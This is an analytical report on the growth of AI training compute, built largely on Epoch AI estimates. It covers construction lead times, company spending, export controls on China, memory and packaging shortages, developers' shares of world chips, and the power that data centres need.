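| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

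A developer can rent hundreds or a few thousand chips from a cloud company within days, which is enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that needs tens of thousands usually has to buy them and wait months for delivery. Meta needed about six months to add 10,000 chips to one of its clusters.

A company with hundreds of thousands of chips often needs a new building to house them. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical. Sites that use more than a gigawatt take longer. Meta expects its Hyperion site, which is that large, to take four to five years. Epoch AI assumed a shorter time for such sites because builders can open them in phases.

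There may also not be enough chips to buy. A manufacturer that wants to expand an existing factory waits 12 to 18 months for equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, and then has to install it and get production running smoothly. A new factory takes about three years to build, and permits and other preparation can add more time.

The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases. Epoch AI therefore estimated that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

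It applied this rule to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. At growth of 2.2 times a year, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expected this around 2035. That five-year delay depends on how the delays add up from one tenfold increase to the next. In a simple version, where the first tenfold increase takes one year longer than it would at the original pace and the second takes two years longer, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in 2033.

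Epoch AI was confident about the direction of the effect but much less so about its size. Its main estimate was that a tenfold increase would add a year, but in discussing the uncertainty, it wrote that the increase might add only four months instead of eight. Companies might shorten lead times by applying for permits before they have the money, or by automating construction. Investors could approve the next step before the last one was complete if they could better predict what a model will earn. But Epoch AI may have missed causes of delay, such as a shortage of trained workers.

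The rule also applies to a company's compute stock, and only indirectly to its training runs. Epoch AI thought training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years if companies gave a larger share of their chips to training.

### What has happened since the forecast?

Spending sped up in the first year. Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025, which is growth of 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would have reached $29 billion by mid-2026. Brockman's figure for 2026 is $50 billion, about 75% more. If we start instead from the $16 billion in media reports for 2025, the same growth rate gives about $35 billion, and Brockman's figure is 42% more. Anthropic's computing bill doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. The $70.7 billion it has to pay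 in the year from October is about three times what it would pay in a year at its second-quarter rate.

The two companies could grow quickly because they were taking over capacity that others had already built or ordered, so this does not show that lead times are short. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic used less. A company with such a small share can avoid waiting for a new data centre by outbidding another customer for capacity, but that option disappears as the two companies' share of the total grows.

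Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts show what it can cost to avoid the wait. Its multi-year commitments suggest that companies are staging their investments less cautiously than Epoch AI expected, committing to the next investment before they know what the last one will earn.

OpenAI's forecasts point to slower growth in its spending. Its total spending was $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its forecasts of revenue and cash burn imply spending of about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. Spending would therefore grow about 2.4-fold in 2026 and 1.8-fold in 2027. These rates are rough, because the 2025 figure may include non-cash costs, and all three totals cover more than compute.

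## What happened when a suspected cause changed?

To find out what drives training compute, we would ideally change one cause and hold everything else fixed. Three events since 2022 come closest to that: a surge in demand after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a jump in how much computing a dollar buys, and US limits on chip exports to China. Growth itself also changed three times (around 2018, in 2020 and in 2025), and in those cases we have to work backwards to the cause. In all six cases, other things changed at the same time.

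### The slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI tentatively suggests that training compute grew quickly before 2018 because researchers had been running experiments that were small for the hardware available. Once they saw that larger neural networks worked better, they could use more of that hardware. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, a training run needed a large dedicated cluster and better chips, so growth slowed.

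If this is right, the largest training runs after 2018 should have grown about as fast as the largest supercomputers, apart from any increase in training time, and they roughly did. Pilz and colleagues found that supercomputer speed grew 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.53-fold yearly growth in training time gives 3.8-fold, compared with the 4.2-fold growth measured for the runs. The explanation also requires runs to have outgrown the machines before 2018, but the supercomputer data can't be used to check this because they start in 2019.

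If something ran out in 2018, it was large clusters. The idle capacity can't have been spare chips in the world as a whole, because the largest training runs have kept taking a bigger share of the world's chips. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, and the largest runs have grown faster than that, even after adjusting for longer training.

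A fall in revenue is unlikely to have caused the slowdown, because hardly any company in 2018 was funding its training runs by selling access to models. A more plausible explanation for part of the slowdown is a pause between one kind of large model and the next. Several of the largest systems of 2016 and 2017 played Go or translated text. The Transformer appeared in June 2017, and language models were still far smaller than those systems.

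### Language models reach the frontier

The training compute of language models had been growing about tenfold a year, but its growth fell to about fivefold a year after they caught up with the frontier in mid-2020. Companies had just gained a stronger reason to scale them up, because Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws that January and GPT-3 had followed in May. If eagerness to scale had set the pace, language models would have kept growing about tenfold a year, and the whole frontier would have grown as fast. GPT-4 would then have used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate.

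A rising ceiling on the size of a single run could explain both this slowdown and the earlier one. Suppose the ceiling was 10²² FLOP at the start of 2018 and rose 4.2-fold a year. By mid-2020 it would have been about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the training compute of GPT-3. Language models could then pass 10²² FLOP without slowing down, because the ceiling would have risen by the time they got there. The match with GPT-3 is partly circular, since Epoch AI fitted the 4.2-fold rate to data that include GPT-3.

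The slowdown may also have been smaller than it looks. When Epoch AI allowed for a sudden jump in 2020 as well as a change of rate, the curve fitted the data equally well, with growth of 6.7-fold a year afterwards (3.5 to 9.3). Budgets could have set the ceiling just as easily as cluster size, because a company that could not build a larger cluster would have trained the same model as one that would not pay for it.

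### The surge in demand after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers sold about 91,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips in the last quarter of that year and about 534,000 in the same quarter a year later, nearly six times as many. Growth in quarterly sales has since slowed to about 2.5-fold a year.

If revenue or chip supply closely controlled training compute, the largest runs should have grown faster once companies had installed the new chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, before the surge. Grok 3, released in February 2025, is the first record-holder that clearly benefited from it. Grok 3 used 17 to 23 times as much compute as GPT-4, depending on which of Epoch AI's estimates we use. Compute therefore grew by a factor of 4.4 to 5.1 a year, no faster than before.

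Much of the new capacity went to serving users, and more companies shared the rest. A surge in sales also raises the total stock less sharply, because the stock already includes years of older purchases. The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI.

But growth might have slowed without the surge. xAI, which trained Grok 3, started in 2023, when investors were rushing into AI. Without xAI, the largest known run by the end of February 2025 would have been GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's two estimates of that model's training compute imply that the largest run would have grown only 1.8- or 3.3-fold a year since GPT-4. The surge may therefore have kept the trend going by bringing in a company willing to build a 100,000-chip cluster.

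Demand is hard to separate from supply here because the H100 became widely available in the same months. Epoch AI links the surge to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the H100. It also sees signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Did cheaper computing speed up training?

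Price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, instead of about 40%. In the theory of the most profitable training run, the price elasticity of demand is between 1.3 and 1.9, so companies should have slowed the growth of training compute to 2.9- to 3.4-fold a year. It actually grew 4.4- to 5.1-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 3.

This shows that training compute can grow at its usual rate for nearly two years while the price of computing barely falls, as long as companies spend more. It does not refute the theory, because the flat period almost coincided with the surge after ChatGPT, and rising demand could have hidden the effect of stagnant prices.

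Blackwell chips then ended the stagnation. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, in constant dollars, show what happened to chip purchases.

| Year to the fourth quarter of | Growth in chip spending | Growth in computing per dollar | Growth in computing bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.6× |
| 2025 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.8× |

Spending grew more slowly when chips improved faster. If demand had otherwise grown at the same rate in both years, these figures would imply an elasticity of about −1, meaning that companies buy less computing when it becomes cheaper. That is implausible, so something else must have changed. The buying rush of 2023 and 2024 may have been fading, or Nvidia may not have been able to make Blackwell chips fast enough. Sales to China also collapsed, with spending on the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, falling from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of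 2025 to nothing in the fourth.

Price-performance is not a fully independent cause either, because it depends on which chips companies choose to buy and on what Nvidia expects them to pay. A better test would use a sudden change in the cost of making chips.

Nobody can yet tell whether growth in training compute sped up in response. Models trained on Blackwell chips began to appear in 2025 and 2026, when the leading companies were disclosing very little. Any response would also come late, since a company has to install the chips and then finish a training run that can last months.

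### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had typically used about 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT as for the last. At that rate, GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. But OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in the cheapest way to improve a model. Until then, developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods that appeared around September 2024 made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new kind of post-training, and match a model that had $200 million of pretraining and $2 million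 of the older kind.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time. OpenAI faced strong competition, and Anthropic's models had been outperforming its own at coding. This competition seems to have led OpenAI to choose a smaller training run so that it could release a better model soon. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

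A shortage of chips is the main alternative explanation. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Using that many for months would have left too few for users and experiments. The shortage explains why GPT-5 was not a hundred times larger than GPT-4, but not why it was smaller than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI already had enough chips to train a model of that size. The shortage mattered mainly because it made every other use of a chip more valuable.

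The decline also happened while OpenAI's revenue was growing, more than tripling in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so more money led to more research computing but not to a larger final run.

Other companies also held back. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

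### What did OpenAI do next?

Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and developers could no longer get large gains from little extra compute. GPT-6 would then probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

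That forecast was almost certainly right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark called it the company's largest training run (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI president Greg Brockman said it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said the GPUs were Grace Blackwell chips (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*).

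OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them running at 40% utilisation for 100 days would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶, but less than the two trend lines from GPT-3, which had reached about 2 × 10²⁷ and 8 × 10²⁷ by September 2026. The length of the run is a guess, so Astra could have used considerably more.

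We can also compare Astra's cluster with the 40,000 to 100,000 H100s that Epoch AI assumes for GPT-4.5. If both runs had the same length and utilisation, Astra used 2.5 to 6 times as much compute, or growth of 1.8- to 3.3-fold a year between the two releases. If Astra's run lasted twice as long, growth was 2.9- to 5.3-fold a year. OpenAI has resumed scaling but may not have returned to fivefold growth a year.

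It could probably have trained a larger model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days. A single run using all that compute would take about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a site large enough for such a run existed nine months before Astra came out. Companies also used their chips for experiments and serving users, and in 2026 those uses may have limited the largest runs more than the size of data centres did.

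### How much have export controls slowed China?

The first US controls came in October 2022. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800, slightly weakened versions of its main chips, until new rules in October 2023 blocked those too. It then offered the much slower H20. Epoch AI's sales estimates show that supply fell sharply.

| Quarter | Nvidia chips made for China (H100-equivalents) | H100s and H200s | Chinese versions relative to H100s and H200s |
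|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 66,000 | 260,000 | 25% |
| First quarter of 2024 | 21,000 | 551,000 | 4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 49,000 | 681,000 | 7% |

Huawei's Ascend chips filled part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that they added about 45,000 H100-equivalents a quarter in early 2024, although the figures are rough. Chinese companies also obtained some chips through smuggling and rented others abroad.

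If chips limit training compute, Chinese runs should have grown more slowly than American ones from about 2024. Testing this would require estimates of the compute used in the largest Chinese runs before and after export controls tightened. But the available evidence is mostly about data centres, whose capacity analysts can estimate partly from satellite images.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (updated in November 2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, that is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, or about 5% using its dashboard's figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. A larger site in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using, has about 123,000 (Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*). Colossus 1 reached 100,000 in September 2024, so China is about two years behind on this measure.

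The projections show China staying about as far behind, in relative terms, as it is now. Today Ulanqab has about 8% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Ulanqab to reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, about a tenth of what it expects at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028. These figures roughly suggest that a shortage can cut capacity without permanently reducing its growth rate. But they cover only a few sites, and construction could fall behind schedule.

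Computing also seems to cost more in China. Epoch AI's capital cost estimates come to about $79,000 per H100-equivalent at Horinger and $68,000 at Ulanqab, compared with $50,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic. Some of the difference may be because Amazon designs its own chips and does not pay Nvidia's margin.

The effect on training runs is probably smaller than the effect on total capacity, because companies can save their best chips for training. DeepSeek appears to be doing something like this. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users and does not plan to train on them. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

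Some companies say they already train on Chinese chips, including Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. It also examines leaked remarks in which DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng compares Huawei's hardware with Nvidia's GB300. The remarks are the closest thing to a direct account by DeepSeek of its computing resources, but they do not include a series of training compute figures.

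The shortage also has causes other than the controls. Chinese customers who order Nvidia's H200 must use it inside China, while Beijing has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. A Chinese company may also train a smaller model because it has found a more efficient method, as DeepSeek did with V3. American companies are not a clean comparison group, because Nvidia could sell them chips it would otherwise have made for China. The controls may therefore have raised American growth slightly while reducing China's.

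### Which explanations hold up best?

A rising limit on the largest cluster that a company can build and pay for fits the evidence better than the other suspected causes. It explains the slowdowns of 2018 and 2020, and why training compute did not grow faster when chip sales grew sixfold. It fits less well after 2024, when companies had data centres large enough for bigger training runs than any they are known to have done.

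The search for profit best explains why OpenAI cut the size of its training run for GPT-5 after finding a cheaper way to improve its models. It does not explain the fivefold rate of growth, or why growth slowed in 2020, just as companies were learning how much they could gain from scale.

Revenue and investment rank third as an explanation of how fast training compute grows from year to year. Investors' money probably made xAI's cluster possible, but the 2023 boom did not speed up growth in the largest runs, and OpenAI's revenue tripled while its training run shrank.

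Cheaper computing ranks lower as a cause of growth, because the largest runs kept growing at their usual rate while price-performance barely improved. Competition has had no consistent effect. xAI entered the field with a very large cluster, but pressure from rivals led OpenAI towards a smaller run.

A proper test would need company records that outsiders do not have. For each large training run, these records would have to show how much compute went to pretraining and to post-training, when the company approved the run, how many chips the company had at the time, and what else it was using them for. With such records from Chinese and American companies, starting before October 2023, researchers could check whether Chinese runs fell behind after Nvidia's supply dropped. They could also check whether a company that suddenly got more chips trained a larger model or served more users.

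## Can chip production keep up?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chipmakers cannot fill all their orders, mainly because memory is scarce. For a few years, a leading AI company can still increase its computing power faster than world production grows by taking a larger share of the chips.

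### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins as a logic wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints the circuits that do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers and cuts them into pieces called dies.

Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data and delivers it quickly to its processing circuits. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies, the same kind of memory that computers and phones use. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce HBM in quantity.

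TSMC then mounts the logic and memory chips side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of weak points in the supply chain, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90%, so a delay at TSMC would hold up most of the world's AI chips.

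The finished chips go to contractors. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as Nvidia's contractors. Data centres also need switches, network adapters and optical links to join servers into a cluster.

TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes another six weeks to six months between a chip's sale and its first use. A chip first used today therefore contains logic that TSMC made roughly five to ten months ago.

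### Which component ran short?

In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Epoch multiplied the number of chips sold by the components in each chip, then divided by world supply. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch relied on outside estimates. For HBM it used Micron's figures for the size of the market.

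A newer estimate is slightly lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), published in May, puts the four companies' share at about 11% for logic and 80–85% for packaging, where it had fallen as TSMC expanded. The companies used nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025.

AI chip designers had 12% of advanced logic, so by outbidding other customers they could in principle have obtained about eight times as much without any new factories. They already had 90% of the packaging, so outbidding could have got them only 11% more than they had.

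But a high share does not prove a shortage. Hardly anyone else uses HBM or CoWoS, so the four companies would take most of the supply even if there were plenty. Tighter US export controls also raised their share of HBM by removing Chinese buyers from the market, which should have eased the shortage. Samsung had shipped Chinese buyers an estimated $1.4 billion of HBM in December 2024 alone, about 8% of that year's world market.

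Customers' behavior is better evidence. By May 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI cites reports that large customers had offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Packaging limited chip production most in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, using the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. Capacity grew 1.9-fold in 2025, while the amount of new computing that companies installed grew 2.7-fold. The difference came mostly from newer chips, which do more computing for each wafer of packaging. The shortage may not be over, since TSMC told analysts in July 2026 that packaging was still short, according to a machine-translated summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

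### How long will the memory shortage last?

New AI chips need far more memory than old ones. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end have shifted later. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that it would last at least until the end of 2027. In October 2026, SK Hynix said the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

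SK Hynix's long-term contracts with 14 customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company said that, counting deals still under negotiation, its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out until 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (董 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

The company has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong. Orders can also exaggerate demand, because a customer who expects to receive only half of an order may ask for double. The long-term contracts require deposits, which should discourage this. Profits are harder to exaggerate. SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), which it could hardly do if its customers could easily buy elsewhere. Investors are less sure that this will last, and by late October the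 company's shares had fallen by about half since midyear.

SK Hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by only about 25% in 2027. HBM can grow faster than that if manufacturers divert DRAM from phones and computers, whose makers already face higher costs. But each diversion leaves less DRAM to divert later.

Chip designers can also use less memory in each chip. Some of SK Hynix's customers are considering memory stacks with eight layers instead of twelve, which would produce 50% more stacks from the same number of DRAM dies. SK Hynix sees this as a way to build more AI chips from a limited supply of memory.

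Such chips would probably be less of a handicap in pretraining than in serving users. Patel and Singh explain that a model writing an answer has to read its parameters from memory again for each new token, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. When a model processes a long text all at once, as in pretraining, arithmetic speed is the limit instead. The handicap would be greater in reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out its attempts.

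### Is logic next?

AI chip designers got more advanced logic in 2024 and 2025 partly by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but that is getting harder. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which other industries also use. In the third quarter of 2026, smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue and high-performance computing 68%. High-performance computing includes other processors besides AI chips, so the 68% does not measure AI's share, but it suggests that phone makers have less capacity left to give up than the 12% figure implies.

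Suppose that AI's use of advanced wafers grows by 70% a year and total supply by 20%. AI's share would rise from 12% to about half in four years. Prices would rise well before then, because other customers would have to give up wafers they wanted.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that "we are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October the company said that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for its customers' finances and the electricity available to them. It had sent a team to the United States to check on power supplies and data centre construction. 박 (2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*) reports that TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027, but according to 郑 (2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*), Wei said he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

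TSMC's statements deserve more weight than most forecasts of demand, because the company loses money if it builds factories that nobody needs. It plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. In October it left that budget unchanged while raising its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The unchanged budget could reflect caution, or the shortage of manufacturing equipment that TSMC also reported.

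### New factories arrive slowly

TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by about 5–9% a year. AI computing has grown much faster because AI chip designers took a larger share of the wafers and got more computing out of each one, and because TSMC put most of its new capacity into advanced chips.

TSMC is now expanding faster than ever. It plans 13 factories in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, some for logic and some for packaging. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, gives dates for two of them. In Arizona, TSMC has built its second factory and is installing equipment, and production is due in the third quarter of 2027. An additional 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, announced in October 2026, should start production in the first half of 2028. TSMC also expects to double its output of 2-nanometre chips in 2027.

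Orders that AI companies place now can therefore do little to raise the supply of logic chips before 2028, except where TSMC has already started building. Memory makers have a similar problem. SK Hynix's newest plant will reach full capacity at the end of 2026, and its next large one won't begin to increase output until 2027.

SK Hynix is putting up buildings early but will open the clean rooms inside them in stages and install equipment only as demand requires (권 and 박 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판*). This lets it expand sooner than a company that still has to build, and if demand falls, it will have paid for the buildings but saved the cost of the equipment.

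### How fast is the world's stock growing?

The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, which is faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in sales. Both rates can be right for a while. If the stock tripled, the chips added that year had twice the computing power of all the older ones together. Take the stock at the start of 2025 as 1 and ignore chips that companies retire:

| Year | Chips added | Stock at end of year | Growth of the stock |
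|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 3 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 5 | 8 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 2.6× |
| 2028 | 31 | 52 | 2.5× |

The growth rate of the stock gradually falls towards that of sales. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which is close to the result of this calculation.

Some recent sales figures point to faster growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips more than tripled in a year, and its chief executive expects it might double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). These figures cover one supplier that is gaining market share on Nvidia, so they overstate the growth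 of the whole market. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin chips by the end of July.

Longer-term forecasts are lower. SK Hynix's finance chief expects the market for AI data centre infrastructure to grow by 40% a year until 2030. If chips keep their share of that spending and price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, the amount of computing power sold would grow about 2.1-fold a year. A lasting shortage could slow that growth by keeping prices high.

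### Who uses the chips?

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To estimate how many chips this could run, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, and divided the power by what each type uses. Over the two years, power capacity grew 9.5-fold, while computing capacity grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more computation per watt.

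A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud bills gives almost the same result for the end of 2025, 1.64 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.74 million. The two estimates differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for the five leading developers. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of them were running at that point, and the last column uses the 16 million figure.

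| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
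| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

In May, Epoch AI wrote that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. The newer figures are consistent with that, but the result depends on how long chips take to install. If they take two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and the five used 51%.

The estimate for Anthropic is weaker than the one for OpenAI because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. The figures for Google and Meta depend on guesses about how much of each company's computing goes to its AI laboratory. Much of the world's remaining supply runs other companies' language models, image generators, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

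### Growing faster than the world

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 0.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 2.9 million a year later. Their computing power grew almost fivefold while the world's total tripled, so their combined share rose from about 11% to 18%. The estimate based on OpenAI's cloud bills puts their growth lower, at about fourfold.

They could do this because they rent most of their chips and can take over capacity that others have built. Five cloud and internet companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic can bid for whatever capacity those owners do not need.

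How long this can go on depends on the starting share and the two growth rates:

share after t years = starting share × (company's growth ÷ world growth)^t

Epoch AI gives an example in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, which doubles it in about two and a half years. It reaches 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three and 84% after five. Seven months after that, it reaches 100%.

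Small changes in the growth rates make a large difference.

| Growth of the two companies | Growth of the world | Time for the share to double | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 2.5× a year | 3.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 4× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 5× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.0 years | 2.3 years |

If growth in the world's AI computing has already fallen to about 2.5-fold a year, fourfold growth could last only about three and a half years from a 20% share. In practice it would end sooner, because Google and Meta own about a third of that computing and are both trying to build leading models of their own. If they rented none of it out, growth in Epoch AI's example would reach its limit after a little over four years instead of five and a half.

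Once a company can no longer raise its share of the world's computing, its own computing can grow no faster than the total. OpenAI's growth would then fall from fourfold a year to perhaps 2.5-fold, unless world chip production grew faster, which would take far more investment. The two companies have not reached that point. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and its financial partners plan to provide them with more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. That is about six times what they had from all suppliers at the end of 2025.

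A single training run can increase its share of the world's chips more than a company can. The chips that trained GPT-6 Astra were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. If the world's stock has grown 2.6-fold a year since the end of 2025, about 30 million H100-equivalents were running when Astra came out, so its cluster was about 1% of the total. If training compute grows fivefold a year while the stock grows 2.5-fold, and runs don't get longer, the largest run's share of the world's chips would have to double every year. After four years it would be about 16%, more than the share OpenAI used for all its work at the end of 2025.

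## Can electricity supply keep up?

The United States can probably generate enough electricity for the largest training runs of the next few years. Delivering it to a single site is harder, because connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years. Companies can shorten the wait by generating their own power or by splitting a run between several sites. They can usually afford to, because electricity costs far less than chips.

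### From chips to gigawatts

The power that a training run needs is

power = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead

The overhead covers everything else in the data centre that uses electricity. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint study by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, estimates that networking, cooling and other equipment in the servers roughly double the power the chips need, and that the building adds another 10–30%. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the total is about 1,500 to 1,800 watts per chip. At 1,500 watts each, 100,000 H100s need 150 megawatts (MW), the peak capacity of Colossus when xAI trained Grok 3 there. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW.

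For a given amount of training compute, a company can reduce the power by training for longer on fewer chips, or by using chips that do more operations per unit of energy. So

growth of power = growth of training compute ÷ (growth of run length × growth of energy efficiency)

Energy efficiency has improved by about 40% a year (30% to 60%) across nine widely used AI chips, according to EPRI, and by 26% a year across a broader set. Pilz and colleagues found 34% a year for the leading supercomputers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Those rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so computing per watt in recent data centres has grown by about 40% a year, which is consistent with EPRI's higher figure.

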